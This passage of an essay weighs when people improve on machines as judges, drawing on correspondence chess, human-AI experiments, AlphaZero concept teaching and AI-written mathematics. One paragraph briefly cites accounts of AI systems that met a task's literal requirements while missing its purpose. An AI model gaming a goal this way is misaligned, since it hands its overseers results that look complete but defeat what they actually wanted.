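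In Edwards's description, a person supplies the ideas and the machine tests them. He also decides which positions deserve days of computing time, and his choice of opening determines whether the game will reach the kind of position he thinks engines misjudge. His role is very different from deciding whether to accept an engine's recommended move.

His wins are some evidence that this kind of work could still help a player win in 2020–2022. But his opponents presumably had plans of their own, and nearly all their games ended in draws. Since he won the title, he may also give his planning too much credit. He himself writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that winning at the highest level has become very difficult.

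Most of the remaining decisions hardly affect the result. When an engine rates four moves as equal, a player can choose the one that leads to the most familiar position or keeps more pieces on the board. The player also chooses when to offer a draw. Uri Blass, another contributor to Uski's thread, expected that the only win in the final might come from someone miscopying the engine's move.

### The arithmetic of overruling

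A person who always accepts the engine's move gets the engine's result. The person can improve on it only by overruling the engine, and every time they do so they may be correcting a mistake or making one. The effect on a game is

net effect = (corrections × average gain) − (mistaken overrulings × average loss).

Overruling the machine improves results on balance only if more than half of the overrulings are right, assuming a correction gains as much as a mistaken overruling loses. If a mistaken overruling loses twice as much as a correction gains, more than two thirds have to be right.

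Suppose a person corrects half of an engine's mistakes and wrongly overrules one in ten of its good moves. Over 40 moves, an older engine makes ten mistakes, and each correction raises the expected score by three percentage points. A newer engine makes one smaller mistake, and correcting it raises the score by only one point. Overruling a good move lowers the score by three points with either engine.

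| | Older engine | Newer engine |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes by the engine | 10 | 1 |
| Corrected by the person | 5 | 0.5 |
| Points gained | 15 | 0.5 |
| Good moves wrongly overruled | 3 | 3.9 |
| Points lost | 9 | 11.7 |
| Net effect | +6 | −11.2 |

The person is equally good at spotting mistakes in both cases, but the newer engine makes fewer mistakes to correct and more good moves that the person could wrongly overrule. For the corrections to offset the harm, the person could wrongly overrule only about one in 234 of the newer engine's good moves.

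A person can help a stronger engine. With the older engine, the person might lose every game alone and still add six points, provided they recognise the engine's mistakes. Two partners with different weaknesses can therefore do better together than alone, as the early freestyle teams did. But the person has to know when to trust their own judgment, which gets harder as the engine's mistakes become rarer.

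Someone who knows about a particular weakness can solve this problem by overruling the engine only when that weakness appears. For example, a person who understood the ring attack could have let KataGo choose every move except the one that saved the ring, and won. This works because nearly all such interventions would be right.

Edwards's observation about locked pawns could give a player a similar rule for chess. But such rules go out of date. A player who learned in 2020 that an engine mishandles a certain structure may overrule a good move in 2026 and may not notice the mistake, because one unnecessary intervention in an equal position usually still leads to a draw.

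### Evidence from 106 experiments

People also overrule machines when diagnosing diseases or looking for fraud. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, examined whether people and AI systems together do better than the better of the two alone. If a person gets 60% of cases right, an AI gets 80% and the two together get 75%, they fail this test because the person has made the AI's results worse, even though the AI has helped the person.

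Vaccaro and colleagues pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, human-machine combinations did 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better partner alone, according to the marketing site Martech Zone. If performance follows a normal distribution, the average combination would rank at about the 41st percentile of the better partner's results. Martech Zone also claims that combinations do worse than "either working alone", but the figure doesn't support this, because it compares them only with the better partner.

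The average combines tasks with different results. Combinations of people and machines often fell short in making decisions but showed promise in creative work, according to MIT Sloan (2024), the business school where the researchers worked. This may be partly because a person who overrules the machine on a decision, such as a choice between two diagnoses, has to replace its whole answer. A person writing a report can keep the machine's good paragraphs and rewrite the rest, so a bad edit spoils only part of the result.

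The results also depend on whether the person or the AI is better at the task. Clark (2024), in *When Combinations of Humans and A.I. are Useful*, explains that giving people the final decision makes results worse when they are weaker than the AI. In his example of detecting fake reviews, the AI alone was right 73% of the time. Suppose a person sees the AI's verdicts on 100 reviews and overrules 20 of them at random. About 15 of those will have been right and 5 wrong, so accuracy falls from 73% to about 63%. To do better than the AI alone, more than half of the verdicts the person overrules would have to be wrong, although only 27% of all the AI's verdicts are.

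These experiments are a useful benchmark, but the most recent are more than three years old. If AI systems have since improved at the same tasks and people haven't, the arithmetic suggests that human overruling will now do more harm. It would do less harm if people had also learned to intervene only where a system is known to fail. The averages cover a mixture of tasks and participants, so we can't infer from them how well a specialist with years of experience of one system would do. Rajlich and Edwards are probably closer to being such specialists than most participants in a short experiment.

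### Why games leave so little for the judge

Nearly everyone who plays chess or Go with a superhuman engine now does worse by judging its moves one at a time. Checking a move they agree with takes time, and overruling the engine usually makes their play less accurate. The best correspondence players may still add a little by choosing openings and plans, but they have less and less to gain as a larger share of games end in draws.

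The rules of both games determine who has won, so a program can play millions of games against itself and learn from undisputed results. Where people disagree about what counts as a good result, a program has no undisputed results to learn from, and a person who rejects its answer may be applying a standard the program lacks.

They are also closed, in the sense that the position and the rules contain everything needed to find the best move. A doctor who overrules a diagnostic program may know something about the patient that isn't in the record, but a correspondence player has no such extra information about the position. Knowing an opponent's habits and weaknesses, such as a dislike of defending, could help against someone playing without an engine, but it is of little use when Stockfish is choosing the opponent's moves.

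Finally, a player has to choose one complete move and can't combine the engine's move with their own, as a writer can combine two drafts. A person who is right about the plan but wrong about one detail can therefore lose its whole benefit. Cramton and Stephen reduced this risk by checking the details of each idea with the engines before they moved.

A correspondence tournament that began in November 2025 is testing a scoring system that slightly changes the goal. Venceslav Rutar, a retired physicist, designed the system, and ten of the thirteen players are correspondence grandmasters. In a comment below Nickel's article, Rutar explains that a win earns five points and an equal draw earns each player two, but a player who draws with more material gets three and the opponent gets one. Engines that aim only to win or avoid losing may treat a 2–2 draw and a 3–1 draw as equally good, so players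 again have a reason to overrule them. That advantage would probably last only until somebody adapted an engine to the new scores, because a program can learn from Rutar's system as easily as from the old one.

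## What is the case for people as judges of patterns that machines find?

Players who overrule a superhuman engine on individual moves usually get worse results. But judging a pattern that a machine has found involves more than deciding which move wins. People can judge an idea from a far stronger player only if they can understand it, and one chess experiment has tested whether they can.

### Concepts inside AlphaZero

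In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that AlphaZero uses and people don't. People who study its games tend to notice themes they already know, so the researchers searched inside its neural network instead. For every position, each layer of the network computes a long list of numbers called activations.

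AlphaZero's search produces a line of play that it prefers and others that it rates lower. The researchers compared the activations along the two kinds of line and looked for a list of weights, v, that told them apart:

minimise Σ|vᵢ| so that v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ holds the activations at step t of the preferred line and z⁻ₜ those of the weaker line. Suppose a layer had only three numbers. At the first step they are (2, 5, 1) in the preferred line and (2, 3, 4) in the weaker one, and at the second step (3, 6, 2) and (4, 2, 1). Only the second number is higher in the preferred line both times, so the weights (0, 1, 0) pick out the difference. Keeping the sum of the weights small sets most of them to zero, which leaves out irrelevant numbers. (All-zero weights would also meet the condition as written, so the method needs a margin as well.)

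The researchers call such a list of weights a concept. For puzzles on the same concept, they use other positions in which it separates good lines from bad ones.

Most of the concepts were useless for teaching. To find out which ones could be taught, the researchers looked for an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of a concept's puzzles. They discarded the 97.6% of concepts for which no such version existed. For the rest, they trained the early version on some of the puzzles and tested it on others. As a control, they trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, and it learned the concept more slowly.

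To test for novelty, they tried to rebuild each concept from the main patterns of activation in AlphaZero's games, and then from those in grandmasters' games. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's games gave the closer match, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. Out of 1,000 concepts, 24 would pass the teaching filter and 17 or 18 would pass both. The novelty filter compares only games, so an idea that grandmasters know but seldom get to play could also pass.

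### What four grandmasters learned

According to *Concepts Discovered by AlphaZero*, a post on Lichess, the four players were Vladimir Kramnik, Gukesh Dommaraju, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each of them solved puzzles on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to the same puzzles, and then solved new ones on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's. Schut and colleagues give the scores without names:

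| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

Scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and fell on 2. The researchers report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error is too small to fit the other figures. Each rise or fall was at least one whole puzzle, and results that spread out imply a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which still makes chance an unlikely explanation.

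The experiment had no control group of grandmasters, although the early version of AlphaZero had trained on random positions for comparison. After seeing a dozen solutions, a player may have learned only that the answer tends to be a quiet, odd-looking move. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but they think it is less likely with such experienced players. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated puzzles would have shown how much of the gain came from the concepts.

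In one puzzle, the grandmaster put a bishop on a natural central square. AlphaZero first put it on a square where a black pawn could chase it away, then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. This seemingly pointless detour draws the pawn forward, which weakens the shelter of Black's king. A few moves later White gives up the queen for a bishop and a knight. White then stands better, but would be losing if the pawn had not moved.

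The grandmasters were judging novelty when they called such moves "something new" and "not natural", but they acted mainly as pupils in this experiment, because the filters had already selected the concepts. No one could explain what the concepts were, either. The researchers offer only rough descriptions and admit that it isn't clear what the puzzles on one concept have in common.

### A pattern in photographs

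In the economics paper *Machine Learning as a Tool for Hypothesis Generation*, by Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024), people's main task is to put into words the pattern a machine finds. The paper studies how judges decide which defendants to jail before trial. An algorithm given only a defendant's police photograph accounted for between a quarter and nearly half of the predictable variation in these decisions. Defendants in the quarter it rated most likely to be jailed were jailed at a rate 20.4 percentage points higher than those in the quarter it rated least likely. The difference between people arrested for violent and non-violent crimes was only 4.8 points.

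Age, sex, skin colour and the facial features that psychologists had already studied explained 22.3% of the variation in the algorithm's predictions. To find out what else it used, Ludwig and Mullainathan altered photographs by computer to make pairs of faces that were as similar as possible except in the algorithm's prediction. They showed the pairs to paid participants, who guessed which face the algorithm rated more likely to lead to jail and then learned the answer. The participants' accuracy rose from only slightly above chance (50%) to nearly 70%.

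The researchers then asked them what the difference was. Many said that one person looked better groomed. A separate group rated real photographs for grooming, and the ratings correlated with both the algorithm's predictions and the judges' decisions. When the researchers held grooming constant and repeated the procedure, people named a second feature, a heavy face. Well-groomed and heavy-faced defendants went to jail less often. Jailing rates differed by 5.5 percentage points between the top and bottom quarters for grooming, and by 7 points for heaviness. Practitioners in a public defender's office and a legal aid society had not known about either feature.

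Ludwig and Mullainathan kept out of the naming because researchers could read their own ideas into a pair of faces, as people do with an inkblot. Agreement among strangers makes this less likely, and the ratings of real photographs test whether the name fits. The study doesn't prove that looks cause the decisions. In a further experiment, participants playing a judge were more likely to jail a defendant if the researchers had randomly altered the photograph to look less groomed or less heavy-faced, but they were not real judges.

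People supplied the hypothesis here and new data tested it, so nobody had to trust an opinion about whether the algorithm was right. But the method can find only patterns that people can put into words, so AlphaZero's concepts would probably have failed at the naming stage, even though grandmasters seem to have learned something from them.

### The 722 manuscripts

The case for human judges is harder to make in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof without them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by an AI model it had not released. They cover 372 families of results, many of them on problems that had been open for decades. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems and published the results it considered significant. The average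 result took about as much computing power as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model*.

Many of the results come with a proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. The Economist counted 127 papers with such code, as quoted in The Week's *Mathspocalypse now* (2026). A few days after the release, the mathematician Melissa Lee wrote in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) that OpenAI's own count was 300 main results. The counts may differ because several papers can share a result, or because OpenAI was still adding code.

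Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the definitions and earlier results. Its acceptance is stronger evidence for the formal statement proved than any referee could give. OpenAI soon withdrew three papers because of an elementary error. All three came from the group without Lean proofs, according to *New Math from OpenAI* (thezvi, 2026).

Lean can't check whether a formal statement matches what the mathematician meant. Suppose someone wants to prove the famous conjecture that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, but writes "by at most two". A prime paired with itself now counts, because the difference is zero. There are infinitely many primes, so the statement is trivially true, and Lean would accept a short proof of it.

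Experts make mistakes of this kind too. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), researchers translated 50 published theorems into Lean by hand and reviewed one another's work. AI systems then found mistakes in 11 of the translations. Seven other theorems were false as published because their papers had left out an assumption, usually a trivial one. A larger collection of 3,604 formal statements has needed 511 corrections, about one for every seven.

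A Lean proof also does not show whether the argument in the accompanying paper is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave ChatGPT a false proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorises the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the expression equals 1. The correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). When they asked for a Lean version of their proof, ChatGPT used the correct factorisation, and Lean accepted the result. A reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the code might have believed the false argument.

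Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in the proof that OpenAI published in September 2026 for the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for a flowing fluid can break down in finite time. One estimate in the paper controls m derivatives of a solution using m + 4 derivatives of the input:

‖N⁻¹F‖ₘ ≤ C ‖F‖ₘ₊₄.

The closest estimate in the Lean code needs m + 5 derivatives, more than the paper's version, so it is a weaker result. The paper's version could still be true, because its argument relies on a sum whose terms shrink like the inverse third power of the frequency, which converges in two dimensions, as does the code's sum, whose terms shrink like the inverse fourth power. But the code doesn't verify the paper's version. Elsewhere, the code proves a different bound by a different method.

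The researchers don't claim that OpenAI's written proof is wrong. They also prove that no algorithm can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical writing, but this result is about the worst case and doesn't imply that people could do better.

Lean also doesn't check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists them, replied that "open" there meant only that he didn't know of a solution. As The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* explains, the model had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. It took a person to see that the model hadn't proved anything new. Experts quoted by Scientific American later objected that two results in OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical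 computer science* used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly.

### How mathematicians received the results

Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University wrote that one of the October results, on the Riemann hypothesis, would have instantly earned a human author a Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics. Others were angry or alarmed. Lee's senior colleague tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. The Fields medallist Terence Tao shared a statement in which the Association for Human Mathematics asked researchers to stop working with OpenAI, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI publică soluții complete sau parțiale pentru 372 de probleme matematice*.

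The independent group of mathematicians that advised OpenAI on the release did not endorse the results. Mediafax's *OpenAI publică sute de rezultate matematice generate de un model AI* quotes the group as calling publication a first step towards human understanding. In Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, Andrew Sutherland of MIT said that people should treat claims that a single agent solved problems in one attempt as unverified until others can replicate them. His doubt is about what the model can do alone and has no bearing on whether the proofs are correct.

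By the end of October the complaints were mostly about the labs' conduct. Mathematicians who met at the Royal Society in London on 29 October criticised near-impenetrable papers and secrecy, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. The Lean expert Kevin Buzzard said there that the labs were doing only part of the job. Three days before the meeting, OpenAI had announced a proof that Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, has a sound mathematical basis. It withheld the 1,147-page proof while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Anders Hansen, one of the three researchers who compared the Navier–Stokes paper with its code, thinks the code probably does contain a solution. OpenAI says its models may have found two separate proofs.

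### People set the goal

Unlike chess and Go, whose rules define winning, mathematics has no rule for which theorems are worth having. Jordana Cepelewicz, who edits mathematics coverage at Quanta Magazine, argues in The Week that mathematicians pose problems mainly because they make "interesting journeys". The search for a solution produces new tools and questions, but an AI model goes straight to the solution. On this view, a correct proof can answer the question without producing the tools and further questions that mathematicians wanted from it.

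The best objection is that people can set the goal in advance and leave the judging to a machine. Someone who wants short, readable proofs can ask for them and have a program score the results.

This works only as far as people can state what they want. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour by AI systems. In many of them, the system did what the task literally required but missed its purpose. The mistaken conjecture about primes would fail in the same way. People often notice what they left out of a goal only when they see a result that exploits the omission. So they have good reason to look at results, although they needn't check every step that led to them.

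People don't always choose goals well either. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that OpenAI says it set its model to work on the Millennium Prize Problems only after hearing that its rival Anthropic had solved at least one. Mathematicians may also lose some of their influence over goals. The Week reports that some have stopped ending their papers with open conjectures, so that bots can't collect them. Tao warned in September that even a rumour of someone working on a problem can now trigger a huge AI effort to solve it first (quoted in Willison, 2026).

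### People must understand a pattern to extend it

Ludwig and Mullainathan argue that a pattern in one set of data is rarely useful until somebody applies it elsewhere, and that people can apply only what they understand. In the bishop puzzle, a player who understands that the sacrifice depends on Black's pawn having moved can look for other ways to provoke that pawn, while somebody who has memorised only the moves can use them in just one position. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports the same complaint from mathematicians about the October release. They may be unable to build on the results because they don't know how the model reached them.

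However, mathematicians can use a theorem without following its proof, and a machine may be able to extend the result. *What the Machine Invented* (Xie, 2026) already searches the October manuscripts for reusable lemmas and methods, but leaves their validity and novelty for later study. OpenAI also reports that its model's disproof in May of an Erdős conjecture about distances between points has inspired further work. That is a company's account of its own product, and it doesn't settle the point, because the people who extended the disproof presumably understood it first.

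The argument from understanding therefore supports only the conclusion that some people must understand machine-found patterns if people are to extend them, which is less than its defenders want. If machines can extend the patterns just as well, progress in mathematics no longer depends on human understanding, though that understanding may still be the purpose of mathematics.

### A person is an independent check

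People may catch some of the mistakes that machines make. In First Proof, a test held in February 2026, mathematicians set ten unpublished research problems. According to The Sociable's *OpenAI submitted models to the hardest math test yet for AI*, AI systems confidently gave proofs for all ten in the organisers' trials, but only two held up when experts examined them. OpenAI entered a newer model and first believed that at least six of its ten solutions were probably correct. Mathematicians soon pointed out possible gaps in one of the six.

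A person who checks the ideas a machine judge has passed can raise the share that are good. Suppose a machine produces 1,000 ideas, of which 100 are good, and a machine judge passes 95% of the good ideas and 5% of the bad ones. It passes 95 good ideas and 45 bad ones, so only 68% of those it passes are good, because bad ideas outnumbered good ones nine to one at the start. A person then examines these 140 ideas and passes 80% of the good ones and 20% of the bad ones. This leaves 76 good ideas and 9 bad ones, so 89% are now good.

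The person is much less accurate than the machine and still improves the selection. Each judge multiplies the odds that an idea is good by the ratio of the two pass rates:

odds = (100/900) × (95/5) × (80/20) = 8.4.

The person's ratio is 4 and the machine's is 19, but any ratio above 1 raises the share of good ideas. Critics fear that people who rely on machine testers will lose the ability to judge for themselves. If that happens, their ratio will fall towards 1, the point at which their judgment no longer raises that share.

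The formula assumes that the person's mistakes are unrelated to the machine's. Other cases give less:

| Who decides | Good ideas passed | Bad ideas passed | Share good |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine alone | 95 | 45 | 68% |
| Machine, then independent person | 76 | 9 | 89% |
| Machine, then person who follows it on half the ideas | 85.5 | 27 | 76% |
| Machine, then person whom 60% of its mistakes also fool | 76 | 27 | 74% |
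| Machine, then person who always follows it | 95 | 45 | 68% |

A person who always follows the machine adds no judgment of their own. Telling people to think for themselves isn't enough, because a mathematician who never sees the machine's verdict can still be fooled by the same plausible argument that fooled the machine. But an organiser can at least hide the verdict until the person has decided, much as Ludwig and Mullainathan had a fresh group rate the photographs.

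The person, judging independently, throws out 36 bad ideas but also 19 good ones, a fifth of the good ideas that remained. This is worthwhile only if losing a good idea does less than about 1.9 times as much harm as accepting a bad one. A wrong theorem that others build on may well do enough harm to justify the loss. But if a bad idea wastes only a few minutes with an engine, it is better to keep all 140. People can avoid much of the loss by sending the ideas they reject for another test instead of discarding them.

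The best objection to the argument from independence is that the check needn't come from a person, because a different AI system may also make different mistakes. The AI systems that audited the hand-made translations of theorems from the *Annals* were an independent check on people's work.

### Limited attention

A human judge has to read what the machine produces. The model spent about three hours on an average result. If a specialist needed two weeks for each manuscript, reading all 722 would take about 30 years at 48 working weeks a year. Many specialists can share the work, but few are qualified to judge any one paper, and Lee notes that reviewing a long technical paper can take years.

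If the machine judges first, the person in the example reads only 140 ideas instead of 1,000, but nobody sees the five good ideas the machine rejected. To look for them, the person would have to read the other 860 ideas, and would accept four of the five good ones along with 171 bad ones.

Referees who fall behind are likely to skim and rely on the machine's assessment, which moves them towards the last row of the table. Mathematicians will probably have to read carefully only the results that many others would build on, and accept Lean's check of the rest once somebody has confirmed that the formal statement matches the intended one.

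### Bias towards the familiar

People tend to reject ideas that look strange. In the collection by Dharna and colleagues, the DeepMind researcher David Silver recalls that AlphaGo's move 37 looked so wrong that some observers blamed the person placing its stones. The collection also mentions machine-designed physics experiments that people dismissed as impossible and later confirmed.

The harm can be greater than this calculation shows. Suppose 20 of the 95 good ideas that the machine passes are unlike anything people have seen. A person who accepts 95% of the familiar good ideas but only 25% of the strange ones will pass about 76 of the 95, as before, but will reject 15 of the 20 strange ones. If people used the machine to find ideas they would not think of themselves, this person has removed most of those ideas while appearing to be right 80% of the time.

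People can overcome this bias when outside evidence contradicts their judgment. AlphaGo won the game, and laboratories confirmed the experiments. A correct Lean proof can provide such evidence for a strange theorem, since nobody can then reject the theorem merely for looking wrong. Mathematicians can still ignore it because it is ugly or hard to read, and it is difficult to tell whether those who do have good taste or are only used to another style.

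### AI judges that improve

AI systems are also getting better at finding errors in proofs. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that OSVerify, an AI system, found a nontrivial mistake in each of the eleven OpenAI preprints it examined. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's internal review had missed, but the main conclusions still held after correction. In another case, a mathematician used GPT-6 Pro to write a proof, and OSVerify found a major error. GPT-6 Pro fixed it, and three more reviews by ChatGPT and OpenAI's programming tool Codex found nothing wrong. OSVerify then found another error that invalidated the proof.

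A machine can evidently do some of the independent checking that people were supposed to do. The three reviews that found nothing used tools from the company whose model had written the proof, so a second opinion may be worth less if it comes from a related system. People still had to confirm the mistakes in the preprints, but examining only the places that OSVerify flagged takes far less time than searching eleven papers.

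As with chess engines, better machine judges leave less for a person to correct. Suppose the machine passes 99% of good ideas and only 1% of bad ones. From 100 good ideas and 900 bad ones, it passes 99 good and 9 bad, so 92% of the ideas it passes are good. The same independent person would raise this to 98%, but would reject about 20 good ideas to remove about 7 bad ones. Unless accepting a bad idea does almost three times as much harm as losing a good one, using the person as a judge of soundness now makes the result worse.

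The only sure way to find out whether people can understand a pattern is to have them try. Schut and colleagues used a machine pupil to predict which of AlphaZero's concepts were teachable, and all 13 concepts they gave to grandmasters had passed that test. The grandmasters' scores did not rise on five of them. Each concept had only about four puzzles before teaching and four after, so some of those failures may be bad luck, but the machine pupil's success didn't guarantee that a grandmaster would learn.
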